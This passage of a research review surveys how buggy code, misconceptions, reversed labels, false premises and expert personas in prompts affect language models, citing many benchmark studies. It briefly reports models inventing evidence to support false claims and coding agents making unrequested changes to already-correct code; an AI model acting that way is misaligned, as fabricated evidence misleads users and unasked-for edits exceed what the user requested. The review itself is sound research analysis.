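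The results for individual models don't quite support the reported average, in which 44 percent of bugs were identical to the historical one. The seven models' rates average about 37 percent, and pooling all their bugs gives about 40 percent. The spread matters more than the average, since the rates range from 15 percent for Google's Gemma-7B to 82.6 percent for GPT-4o.

Implied competence is a poor explanation for these errors. Guo and colleagues also had the models complete ordinary lines with a similar structure, usually from the same files. GPT-4's completion exactly matched the correct line for 29.9 percent of the ordinary lines and 12.3 percent of the bug-prone ones, though the surrounding code implies a similarly competent author in both cases. Either the bug-prone lines are harder, which is plausible since a human got them wrong, or the models have memorized the buggy version.

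A test on newer code suggests that memorization explains much of why GPT-4o repeats historical bugs. Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment on bugs from between October 2021 and September 2023, which were less likely to be in the training data. The share of GPT-4o's bugs that were identical to the historical ones fell to about 21 percent, while Gemma-7B's rose from 15 percent to about 19. GPT-4o's rate should not have fallen so far if identical bugs came mainly from mistakes that anyone might make. The rate of about 20 percent for both models is a rough estimate of how often a model and a person independently make the same mistake, although the older and newer bugs may differ in other ways.

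In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) took 153 places in C and C++ programs where a developer had once introduced a vulnerability and asked Copilot to continue the code from there. It reproduced the original flaw about 33 percent of the time and the eventual fix about 25 percent of the time. It was more likely to write vulnerable code where the original flaw was older. One possible explanation is recall, since older flawed code has had longer to spread through public repositories. Another is that programming habits changed and newer code reflects the change.

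*Model See, Model Do?* (2026) provides more direct evidence by sorting bugs by whether the buggy version, the fix or both were in a model's training data. The training data contained fewer bugs than fixes overall, but the models still tended to reproduce the bugs. Exposure to a bug made a model much more likely to write it, while exposure to the fix alone raised the rate of correct code only slightly. A bug in a prompt may therefore matter mainly because it helps to identify the passage, and a clean, professional file can also lead a model to write a bug if the file is well known for that bug.

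### Coding agents in poor codebases

A coding agent working in a poor codebase could copy its defects, repair them or flag them to the user. Recent studies have measured each of these to some degree, though not all in the same experiment.

The most careful evidence on copying comes from *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026). They turned 144 publicly recorded vulnerabilities from 51 open-source projects into 145 tasks. For each task, they deleted the vulnerable code and had a model rewrite it from a description that didn't mention any security risk. They then ran functional tests and a working attack on the result. They added or removed one piece of the surrounding code at a time to measure its effect on six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

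Adding one insecure example increased the share of programs that worked but were vulnerable to the attack by 6.3 percentage points, even when the prompt also contained code with the right protection. Removing that protection lowered the share of secure programs by up to 8.1 points. Copilot's increase from 6 of 25 to 17 of 18 in 2021 was far larger, but the tasks are too different for a fair comparison.

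One of the vulnerabilities, in an image library, shows how this happens. The library has separate readers for several file formats, and most of them reject an image with a width of zero. The GIF reader didn't, so a zero-width GIF made it divide by zero. With four kinds of context that lacked such a check, GPT-5.4 wrote a GIF reader that passed every functional test but was vulnerable to the attack on every run. When the context included the library's Targa reader, the model reproduced its check and the code was safe every time. Both sets of context came from the same project, so they probably didn't suggest different authors to GPT-5.4. The Targa reader helped by showing that a width could be zero.

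As a control, Yu and colleagues also added security-themed code from an unrelated project, which suggests a security-minded author but doesn't show how this project protects itself. It had almost no effect, though it should have helped if models wrote more securely whenever the context implied a competent author. The author's apparent skill therefore seems to matter less here than a relevant example. But in 1,305 recorded runs, agents came across the project's relevant protection only 27 to 36 percent of the time.

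Untidy code without bugs is an even better test because it contains no errors to copy. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, built six pairs of repositories that behave the same but differ in tidiness. For three pairs, an agent degraded a clean repository by duplicating logic, adding dead code and merging small functions into large ones. For the other three, it cleaned up a messy repository. In one pair, an automated checker found 94 problems on the clean side and 2,825 on the messy side.

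Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 33 tasks ten times on clean code and ten times on messy code, for 660 trials in total. Its pass rate didn't depend on how clean the code was, but on clean code it used 7 to 8 percent fewer tokens and went back to files it had already edited 34 percent less often. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the checker and so has an interest in showing that clean code matters. The unchanged pass rate goes against that interest, which makes it easier to trust.

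This experiment comes close to separating skill inference from copying, and its result favours copying, but it isn't decisive. An agent can run tests and correct a poor first draft, so any early drop in quality might show up only as extra work, and the agent did work harder on the messy code. The hidden tests check what the new code does but not how easy it is to maintain, so an agent that matched its surroundings by writing long, repetitive functions would still have passed. The experiment also used only one model, because the smaller one that Trivedi and Schmitt tried solved too few tasks for a useful comparison.

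The evidence on repair is less direct. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 reports of bugs that someone had already fixed, so the right response was to leave the code alone. Five models in four agent programs made unwanted changes in 35 to 65 percent of cases, not counting changes to tests and documentation. Telling the agents to reproduce the problem first helped, but they then tended to do nothing about bugs that were only partly fixed. So agents will often change existing code when a user says it is broken, even when the code is already correct. This doesn't show that they would repair a bug that nobody had mentioned.

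Models are poor at flagging bugs even when asked to. *PROBE* (2026) compares the bugs that agents report with those that a project's maintainers later fixed. When asked to audit a whole repository, agents reported only a handful of problems and found under 1 percent of the bugs the maintainers fixed. With a purpose-built setup, the best configuration across ten models found 20.8 percent, and at most 8.1 percent of any configuration's reports matched a bug the maintainers fixed. Some of the unmatched reports were real bugs that the maintainers hadn't fixed, so the 8.1 percent figure understates the agents' accuracy. The agents concentrated on local errors such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons.

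An agent that can't find most bugs when looking for them probably won't notice many in passing. It also can't lower its estimate of an author's skill because of a bug it hasn't recognized, unless the bug affects its predictions in some less explicit way, as the reversed operators did for Dinh and colleagues' bug locator. None of these agent studies measures what happens when an agent reads a faulty function on the way to writing a different one. Researchers could plant a known bug in a function the agent has to read but has no reason to change, then count how often it repairs the bug, mentions it to the user, repeats it or makes an unrelated mistake in its own code. Only the unrelated mistakes would point to a lower estimate of the author's skill.

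## When larger models copy flawed context more faithfully

Buggy examples hurt Codex more as it grew, and the mixture formula shows how this can happen to a model that is getting better at prediction. The same authors as before have an overall bug rate of 12 percent. A predictor that has learned only this average predicts a bug 12 percent of the time in every file. An ideal predictor adjusts its prediction to the file, predicting a bug 38 percent of the time after two buggy functions and about 5 percent of the time after ten clean ones. The ideal predictor has the lower training loss, but a programmer with two buggy functions in her file would get better code from the average-only predictor.

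Larger models also know more about programming, which raises their pass rate after any context. Their pass rate after buggy code can therefore rise with size even while the bugs lower it by a larger amount, as happened with Codex. If the added loss from bugs exceeds the gain from knowledge, the larger model does worse than the smaller one, which researchers call *inverse scaling*.

The error can come from the training data rather than the prompt. Suppose 60 percent of the web pages that answer some question repeat a myth. A small model that never learned the myth will write something vague. A larger model that has learned the proportions gives the myth a probability of 60 percent, and at temperature zero it repeats the myth every time. The prompt in this case implies an ordinary author who believes what most people believe, not an incompetent one, and a model that predicts better imitates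 that author more exactly.

### Misconceptions in the training text

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call this sort of answer an *imitative falsehood* in *TruthfulQA*, a false answer that is likely in the training text. They contrast it with GPT-3's answer of 14812 for 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643). A model that predicts text better should make fewer multiplication errors but repeat more myths.

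Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote the 817 questions in TruthfulQA to test whether language models repeat common misconceptions. The questions cover 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracies, and some people would get each one wrong because of a false belief. The researchers tried a first batch on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and removed the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" counted as truthful.

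The largest GPT-3 had the best score, 58 percent, with the Professor Smith prompt. One person with internet access scored 94 percent on 250 of the questions. Within each family, the larger models were generally less truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17 percent less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

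The mirror example also shows a weakness in the measure. Small models got some of their points by giving vague answers, while larger models were more informative. But the trend also appeared in a multiple-choice version, which scores the probability a model gives to ready-made true and false answers. In that version, a 6-billion-parameter model was 12 percent less truthful than a 125-million-parameter one, and no model significantly beat random guessing.

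A more serious criticism is that the filtering kept questions partly because the largest GPT-3 got them wrong, so its low score is to be expected. Lin and colleagues reply that GPT-Neo/J showed a similar trend, although nobody had filtered questions against it. They also found that paraphrasing the questions barely changed the scores, and that larger models did better in every family when they edited one to three words of each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. These checks make it unlikely that odd phrasing caused the trend, and the size comparison within GPT-Neo/J is more reliable than the one within GPT-3.

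The multiple-choice answers have separate problems. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, by the benchmark's creators, responds to the criticism that several wrong options are often paraphrases of each other, so a model could score well by picking the odd one out. The new version gives each question one true and one false answer, and models' scores on the two versions agreed closely. However, *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tells the new version's true answers from its false ones with 68.9 percent accuracy, using six surface features of the answers, such as hedging and length, and ignoring the questions. For example, 25 percent of the true answers open with a negation, against 6 percent of the false ones. Removing the worst pairs left 476 of 790 and changed the ranking of 14 models only slightly, so these cues matter more for absolute scores than for comparisons between models.

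### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest to find more tasks on which larger models do worse. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won prizes. The paper attributes the larger models' worse performance on those 11 tasks to four causes.

Under a "strong prior", memorized text overrides the prompt. Larger models were more likely to answer 3 instead of 4 when told to redefine π as 462 and asked for its first digit. In a "distractor task", the model solves an easier problem that resembles the real one, such as choosing "dog" to complete "A beagle is not a type of". "Spurious few-shot" examples are all correct but share an accidental pattern. In one task, the examples labeled bets as wise or unwise, and every wise bet happened to win. Larger models then labeled an unwise bet as wise when it won.

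The last cause, "unwanted imitation", is the closest to implied competence, and McKenzie and colleagues put both TruthfulQA and the Codex trend under it. The only prize-winning task in this category gives the model two statements, "If John has a pet, then John has a dog" and "John doesn't have a dog", and asks whether it follows that John doesn't have a pet. It does, by the logical rule *modus tollens*. In most model families, the small models scored close to 100 percent and the large ones close to zero. People often get this inference wrong, so the proposed explanation is that larger models learned the human mistake.

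That explanation is plausible but poorly tested. The right answer to all 1,236 questions is "Yes", so a small model that always says yes gets full marks without any reasoning. Accuracy falls with size because larger models answer "No" more often, and imitating bad reasoners is only one possible reason for that. People don't always make this mistake either. Workers the organizers hired to check a sample of the questions agreed with the official answers 98.8 percent of the time, although they could look things up.

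Strong priors and unwanted imitation also cause opposite errors. The larger model gives its prompt too little weight in the π task and too much when the prompt contains buggy code. A prompt that changes a fact in one line is little evidence against the thousands of documents in which π begins with 3, whereas three buggy functions in a row don't contradict anything the model has learned, since public code is full of bugs. A better predictor should therefore be influenced less by the prompt in the first case and more in the second.

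### Trends that turn upward again

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Google researchers Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the 11 prize tasks on PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of the largest models in the contest. Performance still got steadily worse with size on only four tasks. It fell and then rose again on six, and improved on one.

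"Inverse scaling can become U-shaped" offers a speculative, untested explanation for why performance on some tasks falls and then recovers as models grow. On this account, a small model can do neither the real task nor the distractor, so it guesses. A medium-sized model can do only the distractor and is confidently wrong. A large model can do both and picks the right one. A U-shape doesn't mean that a task is solved, since on several tasks the largest PaLM still did worse than the smallest.

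Adding help to the prompt changed results more than increasing model size did. With one worked example, the four remaining tasks became flat or U-shaped. When the example also included the reasoning, models of every size got almost every modus tollens question right. The smaller models could evidently do the logic, so their earlier failures were of performance rather than capability. GPT-4 was near-perfect on the same task without an example, both before and after instruction training, so the recovery didn't depend on that training.

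*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) found a similar reversal on TruthfulQA. Across 63 base models from 16 families, truthfulness fell with size among small models and rose with size among larger ones. The turning point varied from about 0.12 billion parameters in one family to 7 billion in another. Two families trained on curated text, Phi and Qwen3, showed no fall.

The exact turning points are less certain than the overall pattern. For the Pythia family, Amin puts it at 3.5 billion parameters, with an interval from 2.9 to 13.4 billion. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion, so this family may never have turned. Across all eight Pythia models, truthfulness and common-sense reasoning have a correlation of −0.989, so any recovery in truthfulness is probably small. GPT-3 was also still becoming less truthful at 175 billion parameters, far above any of the turning points, so size alone can't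 explain them. The training text probably matters too. In the mixture formula, curating the text removes many of the authors who repeat myths, so a model that predicts the remaining text better has fewer myths to imitate. But successive Qwen generations differ in more than their data, and Amin acknowledges that the comparison can't isolate the data's effect.

*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* also reports that the inverse trend no longer holds, even for base models. Instruction training helps further, with chat models scoring well above base models of similar general ability. The strongest model in its comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level.

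### Where the wrong answer takes over

Misconceptions come from training, but researchers can study errors in the prompt by giving a model wrong examples and checking whether it follows them. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, tested this on 14 text-classification datasets, such as film reviews to label as positive or negative. Each prompt had up to 40 examples, with labels that were all correct or all wrong. In the prompts with wrong labels, every example of one class got the same label.

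With 40 examples, the accuracy of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter base model, was 28 points lower after wrong labels than after correct ones. When half the labels were correct, it lost 12 points. GPT-J was also increasingly likely to choose the wrong label used in the examples over other wrong labels. This looks like copying, because a model that had only inferred a careless labeller should have spread its mistakes over all the wrong labels.

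A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, each of which revises the result of the one before. Halawi and colleagues applied the model's final output step to the intermediate layers to see what the model would have answered if it had stopped there. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same after correct and wrong examples. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged sharply between layers 13 and 14, and after that the wrong examples lowered accuracy. They call this *overthinking*. Switching off everything after layer 16 raised accuracy after wrong examples from 37.4 to 47.7 percent and lowered it by only 1.5 points after correct ones.

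They then looked for the components responsible. *Attention heads* are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Some heads in the late layers attended to previous examples of the same class and made the model more likely to output those examples' labels. Removing five of these heads, about 1 percent of the model's total, closed 38.9 percent of the gap between correct and wrong examples on average, while removing five random heads did almost nothing. Other mechanisms may explain the rest of the gap.

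Overthinking appeared in all 11 models tested, including instruction-tuned ones, with no clear dependence on size. The gap between correct and wrong examples was 12 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 28 for GPT-J and 16 for a 20-billion-parameter model. Among these fairly small models, larger ones didn't reliably copy more.

### Larger models and flipped labels

Among much larger models, the tendency to copy flawed context does increase with size. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples per class and reversed some or all of the labels, so that a bad review might be labeled "positive". They scored the answers against the true labels. Small models mostly ignored the reversal. One large OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3 percent to 22.5 percent when every label was reversed. Reversing all its original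 answers would have given a score of 9.7 percent, so the model mostly followed the reversed labels.

Later tests of small models gave mixed results. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and none ever answered correctly under the reversed meanings. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with about 1.2 billion parameters learned reversed labels to some extent, though it used different tasks and a different score. Whether a small model can follow a reversal seems to depend on the task. The evidence that large models tend to do so is stronger.

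Instruction training weakened the effect but did not clearly remove the size trend. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31 percent when all labels were reversed, but its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never dropped below chance. Flan-PaLM was better than PaLM at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", so it could still learn from examples but relied more on the usual meanings of ordinary words. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) still found that larger models followed reversed labels more than smaller ones, in both base and chat versions.

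### Is following wrong examples a mistake?

Jerry Wei and colleagues treat following reversed labels as an ability that emerges in larger models, while Halawi and colleagues treat almost the same behaviour as a failure. They disagree because the examples don't make clear what the user wants.

Suppose users swap two labels on purpose in 1 percent of prompts, and in the rest they try to label correctly but get one example in ten wrong. After two wrong labels and no right ones, the two explanations are about equally likely. After three, the chance of a deliberate swap is 91 percent. Jerry Wei and colleagues' prompts contained 32 examples, so a sensible person would also conclude that the labels were swapped and answer accordingly, which makes 22.5 percent closer to a good score than a bad one.

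To check whether models were merely learning new names for the classes, Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". The model's early layers did better than chance with the real words but not with the letters. The early layers therefore use the ordinary meaning of the labels, and the later ones override it. This shows a conflict inside the model, but not that the later layers are wrong about the task.

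Prompts with half the labels wrong are a clearer case, because no deliberate swap explains them and the labeller must be unreliable. GPT-J's 12-point loss is reasonable for a model predicting the labeller's next label, which is as likely to be wrong as right, but it is a fault in an assistant, which should give the right answer. Buggy code is clearer still, because each Codex example came with a description of what the function should do, and the code didn't do it. Apart from special cases such as a debugging exercise, no user wants the next function to be wrong in the same way, so continuing the bugs can be good prediction but is a wrong inference about the request.

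### What newer models do with misleading prompts

Newer models still show the π problem, and even after instruction training it tends to get worse as models get larger. In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models, including several versions of Claude, new values for 15 constants. The hardest multiple-choice questions swapped one constant for a very different one and then required several steps of reasoning. On these, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters gave the old answer to 3 of the 15 questions, the 70-billion version to 11 and the 405-billion version to 14. On the easiest questions about the same swaps, the 405-billion version gave the old answer to 7.

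Part of that trend comes from the counting method. An answer counts as stuck on the old value only if the model could answer the original question, and a small model that can't do the physics has no old answer to repeat. But *Code over Words* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, where players rewrite the rules. Larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones when a rule contradicted what they had learned, such as that lava is dangerous.

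False premises in users' questions are a more everyday kind of misleading context. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested models on 1,000 real questions from a Reddit forum, half of which rest on a false assumption. The models answered both halves equally fluently. When asked directly whether the premise was sound, Qwen2.5-7B rated both kinds highly, with average scores of 0.93 for sound premises and 0.84 for false ones.

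Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims into questions that assume the claim more or less strongly, from a neutral inquiry to a demand for an article with citations. They compared models with and without *reasoning*, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The table gives the percentage of true claims that models supported and of false claims that they disputed, averaged over all strengths:

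| Model | True claims, no reasoning | True claims, reasoning | False claims, no reasoning | False claims, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 76.8 | 69.8 | 54.7 | 67.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 80.0 | 77.3 | 59.7 | 66.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.4 | 82.8 | 71.6 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.2 | 86.2 | 68.6 | 73.7 |

Size has no consistent effect on how often these models accept a false claim. The larger Qwen is 5 points better without reasoning and 1 point worse with it. Reasoning helps, but the smaller Qwen also supports fewer true claims when it reasons, so some of its improvement is a general shift towards disagreeing. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, leading reasoning models got worse the longer they reasoned on some counting and prediction tasks with irrelevant details.

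Even with reasoning, the models that Sathyanathan and colleagues tested in December 2025 failed to challenge 26 to 42 percent of false claims, and 37 to 70 percent at the most demanding level. Stronger models released since then may do better. Some of these failures are ambiguous in the same way as reversed labels, because a user who demands an article supporting a claim has specified what kind of text should come next. A model could write the article and still warn that the claim is false. But in about 12 percent of the failures that the researchers read closely, the model invented evidence, almost always after a request to write in support of the claim.

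## Whether naming an expert improves the answer

Buggy code, reversed labels and loaded questions in a prompt mostly make a model's output worse. People most often try to improve it with a persona prompt such as "You are an expert mathematician", but researchers disagree about whether this works. Some report gains of 10, 40 or 60 percentage points, while others find no gain or a loss of a few points. Differences in what each study scored and what it compared the expert prompt with explain much of the disagreement.

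### Reports of gains

One popular method has the model write its own persona. In *ExpertPrompting*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-3.5 three requests, each paired with a paragraph describing the ideal person to answer it, and had it write a similar description for each of 52,000 other requests. GPT-3.5 then answered every request with and without its description. GPT-4 compared the two answers for a random sample of 500 requests and picked the expert answer 48.5 percent of the time and the plain one 23 percent.

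The descriptions contain more than a claim of expertise. For the request "Describe the structure of an atom", GPT-3.5 wrote that the physicist could explain the nucleus, the electrons in their shells, and the electromagnetic and nuclear forces. The answer that followed covered all of these, while the plain answer left out the forces. The description therefore also worked as an outline, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of planning an answer from the benefit of posing as an expert.

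GPT-4's preferences are also weak evidence about accuracy. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) reports a test of the same method on reasoning benchmarks, where each answer is either right or wrong. Accuracy rose by 1 percent on average, and chance would produce a difference that large about one time in five.

Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found large gains in accuracy in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*. Their prompt is a short dialogue in which the user tells ChatGPT that it is an excellent maths teacher and ChatGPT enthusiastically accepts the role. The researchers sampled several acceptances, picked one, and put the whole exchange before every question. Across 12 reasoning benchmarks, accuracy was higher than with the question alone on ten and roughly the same on two.

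The three largest gains came on small puzzles and probably have little to do with implied skill. Accuracy rose from 23.8 to 84.2 percent at joining the last letters of several words, from 55.2 to 89.4 at following a coin through a series of flips, and from 38.7 to 67.7 at tracking objects that people swap. Of the twelve benchmarks, these were the only three on which ChatGPT normally answered without showing any working. With a role, it wrote out the steps. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the plain question has the same effect, and it gave higher accuracy than the role on two of the three puzzles. For the coin puzzle, the role was a coin that always knows which side is up, rather than a person.

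On the nine benchmarks where ChatGPT already showed its working, the role added 3.2 points on average. Two-thirds of that came from AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, and SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic problems. Kong and colleagues tried other roles on both:

| Role | AQuA (%) | SVAMP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 75.3 |
| Maths teacher | 63.8 | 83.8 |
| Mathematician | 60.2 | 82.3 |
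| Police officer | 59.8 | 82.3 |
| Farmer | 59.8 | 82.2 |
| Doctor | 56.3 | 74.4 |
| Writer | 55.5 | 82.0 |

Naming a police officer in the prompt gives more than half of the gain from naming a teacher on AQuA, and most of it on SVAMP. On AQuA's 254 test questions, the mathematician prompt got one more right than the police officer prompt and nine fewer than the teacher prompt. The teacher's lead over the mathematician may be noise. If it is real, it seems to come from a habit of explaining rather than greater skill, since a maths teacher doesn't usually know more maths than a mathematician.

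Salewski and colleagues found that a model impersonating an expert in a question's own subject did better than one impersonating an expert in another subject, but their study had no condition without a persona. The prompt "If you were a bird expert, which answer would you choose?" can also be read as a request to predict that person's choice, and a good prediction for a person from the wrong field includes mistakes. In another experiment, ChatGPT described bird species and car models in about 45 words each, as an ornithologist or as a car mechanic, and an image classifier used the descriptions to sort photographs. The classifier was about twice as accurate with descriptions from the right expert as with descriptions from the wrong one. Again there was no condition without a persona, so it is unclear whether the right persona helped or the wrong one hurt.

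*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested expert roles on 20 models and seven benchmarks and reports gains of up to 44 points, the largest recent claim. The 44-point gain came from Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, on AQuA. The model scored 20.9 percent on the plain question, 23.2 percent when told to think step by step, and 67.3 percent with a role. AQuA questions have five options, so the two scores without a role are close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. Yet the same model, with no role, solved 86.2 percent of GSM8K, a set of multi-step grade-school word problems.

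A model that can do that is probably not guessing at algebra. The more likely cause is the scoring program, which looks for the earliest part of a reply that looks like an answer. A role can change how a reply begins, and so change the score without changing the maths. Scores also fell sharply in some cases. On OpenBookQA, a set of science and common-sense questions, a role lowered Gemma 3's score from 85.4 to 51.4 percent and that of Microsoft's Phi-4 from 73.2 to 40.0. The role is unlikely to have removed almost half of what Phi-4 knew about elementary science.

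### Reports of little or no gain

Zheng and colleagues ran the broadest search for a role that helps. They tested 162 roles (112 occupations and 50 relationships, such as mother or boss) on nine instruction-tuned models from four families, using 2,410 questions from 26 MMLU subjects. No role was significantly better than a prompt without one. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy. Roles from the question's own field, such as a lawyer for a law question, scored 0.4 percentage points higher than roles from other fields. Salewski and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, but this one is too small to matter in practice.

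Roles with more common names did slightly better, as did prompts whose wording resembled the question. These properties might explain some of the difference between roles, but their correlation with accuracy was no stronger than 0.39 in any model and much weaker in most.

The study by Luz de Araujo and colleagues is the most careful of those that measured accuracy, because it first works out what a persona ought to do. It covers nine instruction-tuned models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and 27 tasks with 21,575 questions in all, and it defines three measures. *Expertise advantage*, $\mathrm{Adv}(p, T)$, is the difference between an expert persona's score on a task and the score with no persona, $M(p, T) - M(\varnothing, T)$. It should never be negative, because being an expert in the right field is no reason to do worse. *Robustness* uses a set $I_T$ of personas whose details have nothing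 to do with the task, such as a name or a favourite colour, and takes the worst of them:

$$\mathrm{Rob}(I_T, T) = \min_{p \in I_T} \mathrm{Adv}(p, T)$$

It should be zero. *Fidelity* checks whether personas that ought to differ in skill come out in the right order. It is a rank correlation, Kendall's $\tau$, between the expected order and the order of the actual scores. Without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

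where $C$ is the number of pairs of personas in the expected order and $D$ the number in the reverse order. The six education levels in the study, from "uneducated" to graduate, make 15 pairs. If the scores put two neighbouring levels the wrong way round and everything else in order, $\tau$ is 13/15, or 0.87.

Naming an expert did no significant harm on 78 to 100 percent of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. This is a weak standard, since it includes tasks where nothing changed. The best result was for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, which did significantly better on ten of the 27 tasks and significantly worse on none when the prompt named a fairly specific expert for each question. Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, given a very specific expert, did worse on six tasks and better on three. Across models, naming an expert helped or made no difference in history, and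 hurt or made no difference in physics and engineering.

The details of the expert's description have small effects. Each step up in education added 0.7 percentage points, each step closer to the task's field added 0.2, and each step towards a narrower speciality added 0.8. Going from an expert in an unrelated field to one in exactly the right field takes two steps, so it adds 0.4 points. Zheng and colleagues had found the same figure with different roles and questions.

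The 0.8 points for speciality may have little to do with implied skill either. The researchers had a model write the specific experts after reading the question, so a problem about a cart hitting another object might get "an expert in elastic collisions", which identifies the physics to use. One task asks models to follow a passage that contradicts what they learned in training. One of its sample experts was skilled at applying a text "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which is an instruction for solving the task. This task and history were the only two on which experts helped or did no harm in every model.

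The robustness results need correcting for chance, because the measure takes the worst of twelve names or six colours, and the worst of several harmless personas will usually look a little harmful. If each harmless persona has a 2.5 percent chance of looking significantly worse than no persona, and the personas are independent, at least one of six colours will look significantly worse on 14 percent of tasks. For twelve names, the figure is 26 percent. Colours had a significant effect on 14 percent of tasks for the smallest Qwen model, which matches chance, but on 59 percent for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Chance can't explain that figure, or the drops of almost 30 points. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant attributes helped only those with 70 billion parameters or more.

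### Better ratings without better accuracy

Hu and colleagues found that naming experts in the prompt lowered accuracy on MMLU by 3.6 to 5.3 points. The same experts raised ratings in five of the eight categories of MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests whose answers a language model grades out of 10. Ratings rose by 0.65 points for extracting information, 0.60 for science and engineering and 0.40 for reasoning, and also rose for writing and role-play. They fell by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for the humanities and 0.10 for maths.

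Two of their examples show how this can happen. Asked for an email to a supervisor about a financial report, a model with no persona wrote two plain sentences, which the grader gave 7. With a writing expert persona, it added a subject line and a numbered list of points for the supervisor to comment on, and got 9. In the other example, a model was asked for the probability that two dice add up to at least 3. With no persona, it correctly answered 35/36 and got 9. As a maths expert, it counted nine outcomes below 3, when there is only one, and got 1.5. MT-Bench has ten questions per category, so a single reversal can noticeably shift a model's average.

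Hu and colleagues attribute the split to when the model learned each ability. They argue that a persona hurts tasks that depend on knowledge from the original training, because it pushes the model to follow instructions at the expense of recall, and helps tasks that depend on tone and format, which the model learned in later training. This explanation fits the MMLU result but is less convincing for MT-Bench. They class reasoning as a matter of format and maths as a matter of knowledge and logic, and it's hard to see a reason for this except that the reasoning score went up and the maths score went down.

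Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, tested mostly recent models on logged conversations in which a real user had given a chatbot a role and then a task. They made a second version of each conversation without the role. Both versions had the same formal constraints, such as "exactly 8 sentences" or "no commas". A simulated user continued each conversation for up to five turns. A language model graded the answers on a checklist that didn't mention the role, and a program checked the constraints.

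| Model | Expert depth, no role (1 to 5) | Change with role | Constraints met, no role (%) | Constraints met, role (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.56 | +0.99 | 76.9 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.84 | +0.92 | 80.3 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 2.93 | +0.98 | 80.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.24 | +0.96 | 84.5 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.45 | +0.39 | 78.4 | 58.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.28 | +0.53 | 89.4 | 60.1 |
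| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.26 | −0.01 | 74.9 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.99 | +0.05 | 89.0 | 58.9 |

Expert depth is the grader's rating of how far an answer goes beyond a generic explanation, for instance by weighing trade-offs and handling unusual cases. Naming an expert clearly raised this rating for six models but not for two. In one example, two prompts about predicting sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries differed only in the phrase "as a data scientist". Without the phrase, the model described a standard prediction pipeline, but with it, the model dealt with the shortage of positive cases and warned that the usual fluid treatment could be dangerous for patients with brain injuries.

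All eight models got worse at meeting the constraints when given a role, by 17 to 30 points. A program checks the constraints, so the scores don't depend on a grader's taste. The models' scores were spread over 15 points without a role but all fell between 52 and 60 percent with one, which suggests that the damage depends more on the constraint than on the model. Scores dropped most for constraints on the body of the answer, such as required or forbidden words and length limits, and less for titles and section labels. Hu and colleagues say that personas help with following a format, but their evidence is the opinion of a grader, who may reward an answer that looks well organized even if it breaks a rule.

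The ratings are fairly reliable, within limits. Three people graded 100 pairs of answers without knowing which had the role, and agreed with the automatic grader about as often as with each other. Ji and colleagues also regraded 200 pairs with models from three other developers. All four graders rated answers with the role as more complete and usable, but Claude Opus's ratings showed almost no gain in depth. Two graders rated the content slightly more correct with the role, and two rated it less correct. So the finding most relevant to competence, that an expert role makes answers more correct, depends on the grader.

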